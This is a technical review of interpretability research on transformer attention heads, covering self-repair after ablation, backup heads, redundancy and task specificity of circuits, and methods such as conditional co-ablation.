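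The researchers resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with its total effect, which includes the response of later layers.

Removing a layer can also deprive later layers of information, so the total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect. In most layers it was smaller. To see why, the researchers measured how the direct effects of the later components changed:

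$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{c}\left(\mathrm{DE}_c^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_c^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

Here $c$ runs over the attention layers and MLP blocks after the ablated layer, and $\mathrm{DE}_c$ is the direct effect of component $c$. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Around the middle of the network, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, it was incomplete in every layer after the thirteenth.

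Some MLP blocks also contributed to this recovery, along with later attention layers. These blocks normally reduce the logit of the preferred answer, and they reduced it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. For example, if an attention layer adds 1.0 to the logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.6, ablating the layer removes both effects and the logit falls by only 0.4. The layer's direct effect then overstates how much the model depends on it, even though no other component has replaced its function.

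Later attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early in the network. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all the response came from MLP blocks. The 70% figure therefore doesn't measure how much other heads can replace. Because the experiment removed whole layers, it also can't show which heads compensated, or whether heads in the same layer could have replaced one another.

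### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on general text instead of a narrow set of prompts. They studied models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens per model. They resample-ablated each head and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

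where the first term is the change in the logit of the correct next token and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair for each head over the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family. It was usually partial but varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to enough to raise the correct token's logit above its value before the ablation.

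Some of it involved no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, these models divide the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no other components after it, the change in the logit is

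$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation raises $S/S'$ to 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 9.5, which rescaling by 1.02 increases to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. More than a third of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although nothing has replaced the head.

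Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to stop extreme cases from dominating the average. The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on about 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

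Neurons in the last MLP block also contributed to self-repair. In more than 40% of the cases studied in Llama-7B, a single neuron, out of about 11,000 in the block, offset at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8. Many of the most active neurons had been opposing the head's prediction and opposed it less once the head was gone. The neurons that contributed varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

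These findings support only part of the sceptics' case. They show that a head's direct effect is a poor guide to what the model would lose without it. But Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is so unevenly distributed that the same heads will often still rank highest after partial self-repair. Self-repair would need to be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers, to hide an important head altogether.

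Rushing and Nanda also found better evidence that backup name movers can copy names themselves. On more varied text, these heads sometimes copied names even when nothing had been ablated. They also began copying names when they received the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. The backups therefore seem to respond to the same cue as the name movers, and to stay mostly inactive when an earlier head has already responded to it.

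A similar response occurs among retrieval heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that backup heads in Pythia-410M contributed more as the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one. However, when Lin and colleagues masked active retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to zero even though other heads started copying.

### Grouping heads by their weights

Backup heads are hard to find if researchers must first guess which heads to remove. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* looks for groups of related heads without running the model on any text. Each head writes to the residual stream and reads from it through fixed matrices, so the weights show which heads are well placed to communicate. The paper scores the connection from one head to a later one by

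$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $W$ is the matrix through which the first head writes, $R$ is the matrix through which the second reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the second head can't read anything the first one writes. It is high when the first head writes most strongly in the directions to which the second is most sensitive. Each pair gets separate scores for the second head's queries, keys and values.

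In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads were unusually strong compared with others of the same type that spanned the same number of layers. A clustering algorithm sorted the connected heads into five communities. One of these, with 30 heads, contained the five strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers. The five induction heads stayed together in all ten runs.

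A high score shows only that two heads could communicate, so the paper tested the community by removing it. The input was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The paper measured copying by how much better the model predicted the second block than the first. For the intact model, this advantage was 12.40 nats. The next table gives the share of this advantage lost under mean ablation. Each random comparison is the median of five sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

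| Heads removed in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying lost | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| L4H11, which attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

L4H11 and the other 24 members are a real example of heads B and C. Removing L4H11 caused a loss of 1.9% and removing the other 24 caused a loss of 13.5%, but removing them all caused a loss of 72.9%. The interaction term, which is the loss beyond the sum of the two separate losses, is therefore 57.5 percentage points. Neither separate result would have looked remarkable, because L4H11 seemed almost irrelevant and removing one random set of 24 heads caused a larger loss (36.1%) than removing the 24 members.

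One likely explanation is that several heads can supply the previous-token information that induction heads need. L4H11 has the strongest connection to the keys of all five induction heads. If other members of the community provide the same information, copying would survive the loss of either L4H11 or those members, but not the loss of both. The 72.9% would then partly reflect induction heads that still work but have lost their input, so it does not mean the other 25 heads can copy text by themselves.

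This result appears to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's anecdotal remark that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be self-repaired, but the two may be compatible. If several heads supply the same information at the same time, the model can keep working after losing one of them, even if no other component changes its behaviour. A search for heads that become more active after an ablation could miss this kind of redundancy, because it involves no self-repair.

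The heads were grouped using only their weights, but this community was chosen for removal because it contained the known induction heads. The paper did not test what the other four communities do.

### Larger models and weaker comparisons

The same experiment on five more models gives mixed support for the idea that a larger community of heads performs the function. In the next table, "same layers" means random heads matched to the community layer by layer, and "outside" means the same number of random heads from outside the community. The paper drew new random sets for this comparison, so the values for GPT-2 small differ slightly from those above.

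| Model | Community | All heads | Five induction heads: copying lost | Community: copying lost | Random, same layers | Random, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 | 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 | 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
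| Pythia-160m | 25 | 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2-medium provides the best evidence for redundancy. Removing its five strongest induction heads hardly affected copying, but removing the whole 47-head community they belong to nearly eliminated it. Removing random sets of 47 heads had little effect. Removing the other 42 members while keeping the five reduced copying by 75.4%. A researcher who had tested only the five would have wrongly concluded that copying did not depend on induction heads or that it was spread across the whole model.

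Removing the five heads may also have had little effect because GPT-2-medium has more than five good induction heads. The paper ranked induction heads by their attention patterns, not by how much damage their removal did, and five heads are a smaller share of a larger model. Having more good induction heads would still be redundancy, but it would not necessarily involve backup heads that activate after a failure. Redundancy also does not clearly increase with model size, since removing five of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads reduced its copying by 41.3%.

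In GPT-2-large, the community contains a quarter of all heads. Removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so much of the damage was not specific to copying. The drop in copying ability exceeds 100% because the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one. Removing random sets of heads of the same size also reduced copying ability by at least a fifth.

GPT-Neo's result is uninformative, because removing random heads from the same layers did nearly as much damage as removing the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of the model's heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched comparison therefore had to reuse 222 of the community's own heads, which explains its 90.5% loss. A more useful comparison removed 443 heads from outside the community and caused a loss of only 2.9%. Copying therefore depends on something inside the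 community, but the community is so large that this result does little to locate it.

### When redundant heads fail together

Having several heads that can do the same job protects a model only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Heads can share a weakness by reading the same directions in the residual stream or relying on the same earlier heads.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested shared directions by leaving every head in place and deleting two dimensions of the residual stream. It first found the ten directions that the model's heads and embedding matrices use most. Of these, it chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token itself, because an induction head has to find the right place in the text. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the experiment replaced the residual stream $x$ with

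$$x' = x - VV^\top x$$

at the input of every layer and again before the model computed its logits.

In GPT-2 small, this removed 2 of the 768 dimensions and reduced copying ability by 92.3%, whereas deleting two random directions reduced it by 0.2%. The loss on the first block of random tokens hardly changed, from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, but the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.25 to 11.89, so the model barely benefited from the repetition. Backup heads evidently could not compensate, presumably because they needed the same two directions.

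The paper repeated the deletion in five other models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and copying fell by 82 to 96%. But the deletion also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, with loss rising by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. A rise of 8.1 nats means that the probability given to the correct token typically falls by a factor of more than 3,000, so the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict text, not just to copy it. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of positional information instead removed slightly more of the copying and raised loss on ordinary text less, so the chosen pair was not uniquely important there.

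Like zero ablation, the deletion removes the constant part of the signal, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs.

The name-mover circuit shows how redundancy can fail when heads share an input. The name movers rely on a signal from the S-inhibition heads to avoid copying the wrong name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored the wrong name by nearly as much as it had favored the right one. The backup heads did not correct the error because the name movers were still copying a name, so there was no missing output to replace.

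A change in wording can cause the same kind of error without any ablation. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name as well: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day." The model then had to name the person John gave a bottle of milk to. It preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

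## Whether the important heads serve one task or many

If important heads are useful modules, removing the heads that matter for one ability should leave unrelated abilities intact, and different search methods should find the same heads. The five-head sets of Bair and colleagues largely support the first prediction. Li and Subramani tested both predictions on larger circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and most of the circuits that contained heads failed.

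### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-trained version, and Qwen3-4B. The models had to add two-digit numbers, evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identify indirect objects, pick an object's colour from a list of lettered options, and answer the easy and the challenging questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test.

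For each question $x$, they made a corrupted version $x'$ with a different right answer, for example by changing the numbers in a sum or reordering the options. They then estimated the importance of each component $c$ with a gradient method called EAP-IG:

$$\hat{e}_c = \bigl(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\bigr)^\top \, \overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}}$$

Here $a_c$ is the component's output, $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer, and the bar marks an average over five points between the two inputs. Averaging makes the estimate less dependent on the gradient at a single point. The other method, RelP, uses a similar product but treats the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient.

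The top 10% of components for example $i$ form that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every component that appears in at least half of 1,000 such circuits. Li and Subramani built one set of circuits from heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They evaluated both sets with three measures.

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

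$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity compares the damage from zeroing the circuit with the damage from zeroing a random control set $R$, drawn from outside the circuit and intended to have the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(M \setminus R) - \mathrm{Acc}(M \setminus S)}{\mathrm{Acc}(M)}$$

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the circuit for task $B$ is missing, then

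$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If removing addition's own circuit lowers its score by 60 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the gap is 5 points.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
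| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks stayed much the same from one example to the next, but they were barely specific to their task. The 5.4-point gap under RelP came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Mean ablation gave similar averages, 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of a task.

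Switching between the two methods also changed a circuit's components more than switching tasks did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If each circuit had 60 components, these overlaps would mean about 22 and 43 shared components, respectively.

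In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained an adjustable gate for every head in several Llama 3 models and found multiple small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task. This may explain how two methods can return different circuits for the same task without either being wrong. They also found that a head's role depends on the other heads, which they describe as low modularity.

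### How much the MLP blocks explain

These results are weaker evidence against claims about heads than they first appear, because many of the circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP blocks, the top 10% of components is 24, and almost all of those EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Any two such circuits must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks are.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contained 29 of the 672 heads and all 28 MLP blocks. A model with no working MLP blocks could hardly do anything, so removing this circuit would damage every task even if all 29 heads mattered only for arithmetic. The circuit also leaves no MLP blocks for the random control, so comparing the two probably makes the circuit look more necessary than it is.

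Size may also help explain why neuron circuits were more specific, since removing more of a model makes it harder to damage only one task. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG neuron circuit contained 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, or less than 1%. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons selected per example from 10% to 30%, the average specificity gap across models fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG.

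### Three heads in all six circuits

The six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. To see what these heads do, Li and Subramani recorded where they attended just before the model answered, using 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Attention to the marker that opens the text | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% |
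| L15H18 | 14% | 74% |

L4H10 mostly attends to the attention sink. L15H18 attends to whatever the task depends on, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in logic, and 47% on the names in indirect object identification. L9H21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt. On the three multiple-choice tasks, it ranks in about the top tenth of the model's heads for attention to the answer labels.

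L15H18 could therefore specialise in finding the relevant tokens and still be useful for many tasks. But attention patterns alone cannot show how much any task depends on it. Li and Subramani did not report the effect of removing each of the three heads on its own, so it is unclear whether any of them is a universal head.

### Why removing five heads can still be selective

Bair and colleagues removed five heads and mostly damaged one ability, but removing one of Li and Subramani's circuits damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. At least four differences between the experiments could explain this contrast.

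| Difference | Bair and colleagues | Li and Subramani | Tested as an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the removed set | 5 heads | About 20 to 105 components under EAP-IG | Partly |
| MLP blocks | Left in place | Removed with the heads | No |
| Components important for many tasks | Universal heads filtered out | Kept in the circuits | Partly |
| Tasks | Maths, coding, swearing and rhyming, checked against general benchmarks | Six short-answer tasks, three of them multiple choice | No |

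Size is the easiest explanation to check, because Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with circuits built from the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30% of components. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were still mostly not task-specific at 5% and above. At 1% (seven components per example in Llama-3.2-3B), the addition circuit was task-specific in most models. This suggests that size matters for addition, the task closest to the maths tests that Bair and colleagues used. However, even these small circuits were mostly MLP blocks, so they are not directly comparable to a set of five heads.

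It is plausible that the MLP blocks concealed task-specific heads, but nobody has tested this by repeating the comparison with circuits made only of heads. RelP's circuits contained a larger share of heads in some tasks, but their low average necessity makes them a poor test. If a circuit matters little more than a random set, its specificity is hard to interpret.

Li and Subramani tested something similar to filtering. For each pair of tasks, they took the components that appeared in every example's circuit, separated those shared by both tasks from those exclusive to one, and removed each group by itself. Removing the exclusive components generally damaged the other tasks about as much as the task they came from. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

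This is evidence against filtering as a complete explanation, but the filter was weak. A component exclusive to addition when compared with logic could still be in the circuits for the other four tasks. The success with addition also doesn't show that any heads are specific to addition. In both Gemma models, the EAP-IG addition circuit contained no heads, so its exclusive components must have been MLP blocks. That would fit the earlier finding that MLP blocks do the calculation and heads fetch the numbers.

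The two studies also differ on which heads are shared. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-3B, Bair and colleagues identified L0H22, L0H23 and L1H23 as universal heads. Li and Subramani found three heads in all six circuits of the base version, but none of them match. The difference in training might contribute, and so might the difference in methods. EAP-IG gives a head a score of zero if its output is the same on the original and corrupted questions, whereas zero ablation also removes the constant part of its output. Early heads that provide a constant signal could therefore look universal under zero ablation and irrelevant under EAP-IG.

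The choice of tasks also affects which heads count as specific. Bair and colleagues found that L0H16 behaves much like L0H14, the Llama-3.2-3B head that seems to handle the multiple-choice format. Such heads would be specific to that format but shared by every subject tested in it. Three of Li and Subramani's tasks use lettered options, and two of those come from the same science test. Including such similar tasks among the "other" tasks lowers the specificity gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

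Bair and colleagues' task comparisons are also incomplete, because their detailed results don't show how removing the maths heads affects coding or how removing the coding heads affects maths. But the top five heads they list for GSM8K and for MBPP in Llama-3.1-8B don't overlap, which is indirect evidence that the two abilities are separate.

*CASS* (2026), a paper on combining models, ranks heads by how far their contribution to a task exceeds their average contribution. The top 20% of heads overlap moderately between coding and mathematics, but little between many other pairs of tasks. This ranking is similar to filtering out universal heads, because a head that contributes equally to every task scores low on all of them. The low overlap is therefore partly built into the score, and the ranking does not establish that removing the selected heads would damage only one task.

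### Two kinds of heads for learning from examples

A head may also seem important for a task because its behaviour correlates with that of the heads that matter. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) investigated this problem in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They studied few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", it should answer "slow".

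Researchers had proposed two explanations. Induction heads might find a similar earlier case and copy what followed it, or function-vector heads might produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite", which later components apply to the new word.

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for both behaviours. The induction score measures how closely a head's attention follows the induction pattern on a repeated sequence of random tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for that task, $\bar{h}_t$, and measured how far this restored the right answer $y$:

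$$S_{FV}(h) = f_y(\tilde{x};\, h \leftarrow \bar{h}_t) - f_y(\tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f_y$ is the model's output for the right answer. A high score means the head's output carries task information that the shuffled examples no longer provide.

The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15% overlap in the others. Yet the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing heads in order of induction score would therefore also remove many heads with fairly high function-vector scores.

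To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads intact when removing function-vector heads. They call this exclusion. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in every prompt.

Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. But when the top function-vector heads were protected, removing induction heads did about as little harm as random removal in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage when the top induction heads were protected. The difference between the two kinds of heads grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

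This is good evidence that the larger models depend more on function-vector heads than on induction heads for these tasks, but it does not show that induction is useless. Exclusion protects any head that ranks in the top 2% on both scores, so the experiment leaves open whether such a head's induction behaviour contributes to its importance. Induction may also matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but that no heads had changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism.

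Induction heads can also be essential for a different task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the patterns in sequences of artificial tokens. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

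### Why two measures give opposite answers

The experiments that first linked induction heads to in-context learning measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, rather than few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt call this measure the token-loss difference. A larger value means that the model benefits more from the additional context.

When Yin and Steinhardt applied this measure to 10,000 texts, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. The same ablations therefore support opposite conclusions about which heads matter for in-context learning, depending on how researchers define it.

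In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in three models with about 3 billion parameters or somewhat fewer. One was a conventional model, another gained layers during training by copying existing ones, and the third applied some of its layers twice. The researchers also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain the reversal.

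After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads to predictions early in the text. The damage from removing function-vector heads then mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. A difference between two losses hides damage that is equal at both positions, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
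|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Function-vector heads | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Induction heads | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

In this example, removing function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, yet the token-loss difference stays the same because it measures only how much the damage grows with context. In the conventional model that Kapl and colleagues tested, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads for predicting later tokens, even though removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more. In the two models that copied or reused layers, induction heads eventually became more important.

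### Heads that help with one task and hinder another

Function-vector heads do not all push towards the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on hidden rules. Each prompt contained four labelled pairs of numbers and a fifth pair for the model to label. Under one rule, a pair was labelled A if its two numbers added up to more than 7 and B otherwise.

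Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the example labels and sorted them into writers, which supported the right label, and cancellers, which suppressed it. In Pythia-410M, on a group of rules that included this one, zeroing the writers reduced the right label's average log-probability advantage over the wrong one by 0.25 nats. Zeroing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and zeroing both groups left it almost unchanged. An experimenter who only zeroed both groups together could conclude that none of these heads mattered.

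The same heads can also help on one task and hurt on another. Removing this group of cancellers lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56 when Pythia-410M had to give antonyms, so the group was helping on that task. On questions about capital cities, the group still suppressed the right answer. These heads are neither task-specific nor universal, because they affect several tasks in different ways. Wang's evidence comes from small models that labelled only 55 to 61% of the number pairs correctly before any ablation, so it is unclear how common such reversals are in more capable models.

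### What a claim of specialisation must show

A claim that a set of heads is specialised needs a control set matched in size, layers and component types. Otherwise, removing the heads may do damage only because that part of the network is vulnerable. If heads with different functions have correlated scores, the experiment also needs something like Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion. Claims about shared heads need a comparison with chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for heads involved in both sycophancy and lying, and selects about $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task. Two random selections of that size share about one head on average. The paper also compares the actual overlap with random selections that account for layers.

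If the heads serve only one task, disabling them should do little harm to unrelated tasks, including some that share the target task's answer format and some that don't. If the maths questions are multiple choice and the reading questions are free text, a head that handles answer letters could look like a maths head. A task closely related to the target can help test whether the result generalises, but it should not count as unrelated.

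Accuracy and average log-probability can move in opposite directions, so one metric is not enough. In one of Wang's experiments on Pythia-410M, removing writers and cancellers together reduced the right label's average log-probability advantage by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen when small changes correct many narrow errors while large drops on a few other questions lower the average.

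Different methods should also find the same heads. Bair and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B in four ways, and all four found L15H13 and L16H21 for GSM8K, L24H31 for coding, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyming. The four searches had no head in common for any of the three WMDP subjects. All four searches zeroed heads, so they are not fully independent, but a separate study using resample ablation also found the two maths heads. L15H13 and L16H21 are therefore among the best-supported examples of task-specific heads, although their effect on coding still needs testing.

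## What compensates when important heads are removed

When a model keeps working after an important head is removed, other components may have taken over the head's function, or components that were suppressing the right answer may now suppress it less. If other components take over, the model can keep an ability even after all the original heads are removed, but weaker suppression can only reduce the loss.

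Two papers from 2026 explain compensation differently. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation, a way to find heads that become important once others fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that no additional components need to become active, because later components already counteract the signal that the experimenter removes. Both groups tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, so readers can compare their results head by head.

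### Scoring heads after removing the main ones

Conditional co-ablation starts with a primary set $S$, the heads that an experimenter already knows to be important. The experimenter removes each other head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without $S$, and records how the logits $z$ change:

$$\delta_u = z - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

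The subscripts on $z$ list the missing heads. The head's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $v_i$ is the change in token $i$'s logit, $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The size $\mathcal{E}$ is large when the logits of likely tokens change relative to one another. It is zero when every logit shifts by the same amount, since that leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A head scores zero if removing it has the same effect with and without $S$, however important it is.

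The proof that scores from the intact model can miss a backup uses a very simple model. A signal $q$ equals 1 while the primary heads work and 0 once they are gone. The backup's activation $a$ enters the logits only through the term

$$\bigl[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\bigr]\,w$$

where $w$ is the push towards the right answer. While $q$ is 1, the backup's activation is multiplied by zero, so the backup looks exactly like a head that the model ignores. When $q$ drops to 0, the backup supplies the whole of $w$.

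For heads B and C in the worked example, the growth in C's effect equalled their interaction term. Gong and colleagues prove a general version for a primary set of any size:

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

The change in a head's effect is the sum of its interactions with every group of heads in $S$. With three name movers, there are seven interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs and one with all three. Two removals are enough to measure the total but not the separate interactions, and positive and negative ones can cancel out. Scanning the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three name movers takes 283 runs. A full scan of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

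### Finding the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and tested whether the method could find the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. On their prompts, the intact model favoured the right name by an average logit difference of 2.57. The next table shows how much of that difference zero ablation removed.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
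|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group of heads seems to matter much while the other is present. Removing both did 1.9 times the damage expected from adding up the effects of removing each of the eleven heads alone. About half of the original logit difference still remained, and the model chose the right name in 71% of cases, so other components must also support the answer.

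Gong and colleagues compared ranking methods by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where chance is 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single-head ablation and 0.665 for the best gradient score from the intact model. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from subtracting the importance each head had before the removal. Results were similar with mean and resample ablation.

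The top of the ranking is less impressive. Only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and six were in the top 20.

The comparison is also biased towards the new method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy what they attend to, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were already known backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single-head ablation scored 0.444, so the new method's advantage does not depend on how the original list was made.

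To check whether the result was a general response to damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that most resembled the name movers in depth, in the harm done by removing them, and in how much removal changed the model's output. With the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the score fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. A practical weakness is that the experimenter has to choose the primary set. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced the score to 0.74.

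Real backup heads are somewhat active even in the intact model, so it contains clues to which heads they are. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. These results are consistent with the proof, which covers only measures of a head's own activity and importance. The first ranking compares heads with one another, and the second relies on knowing what a name mover does.

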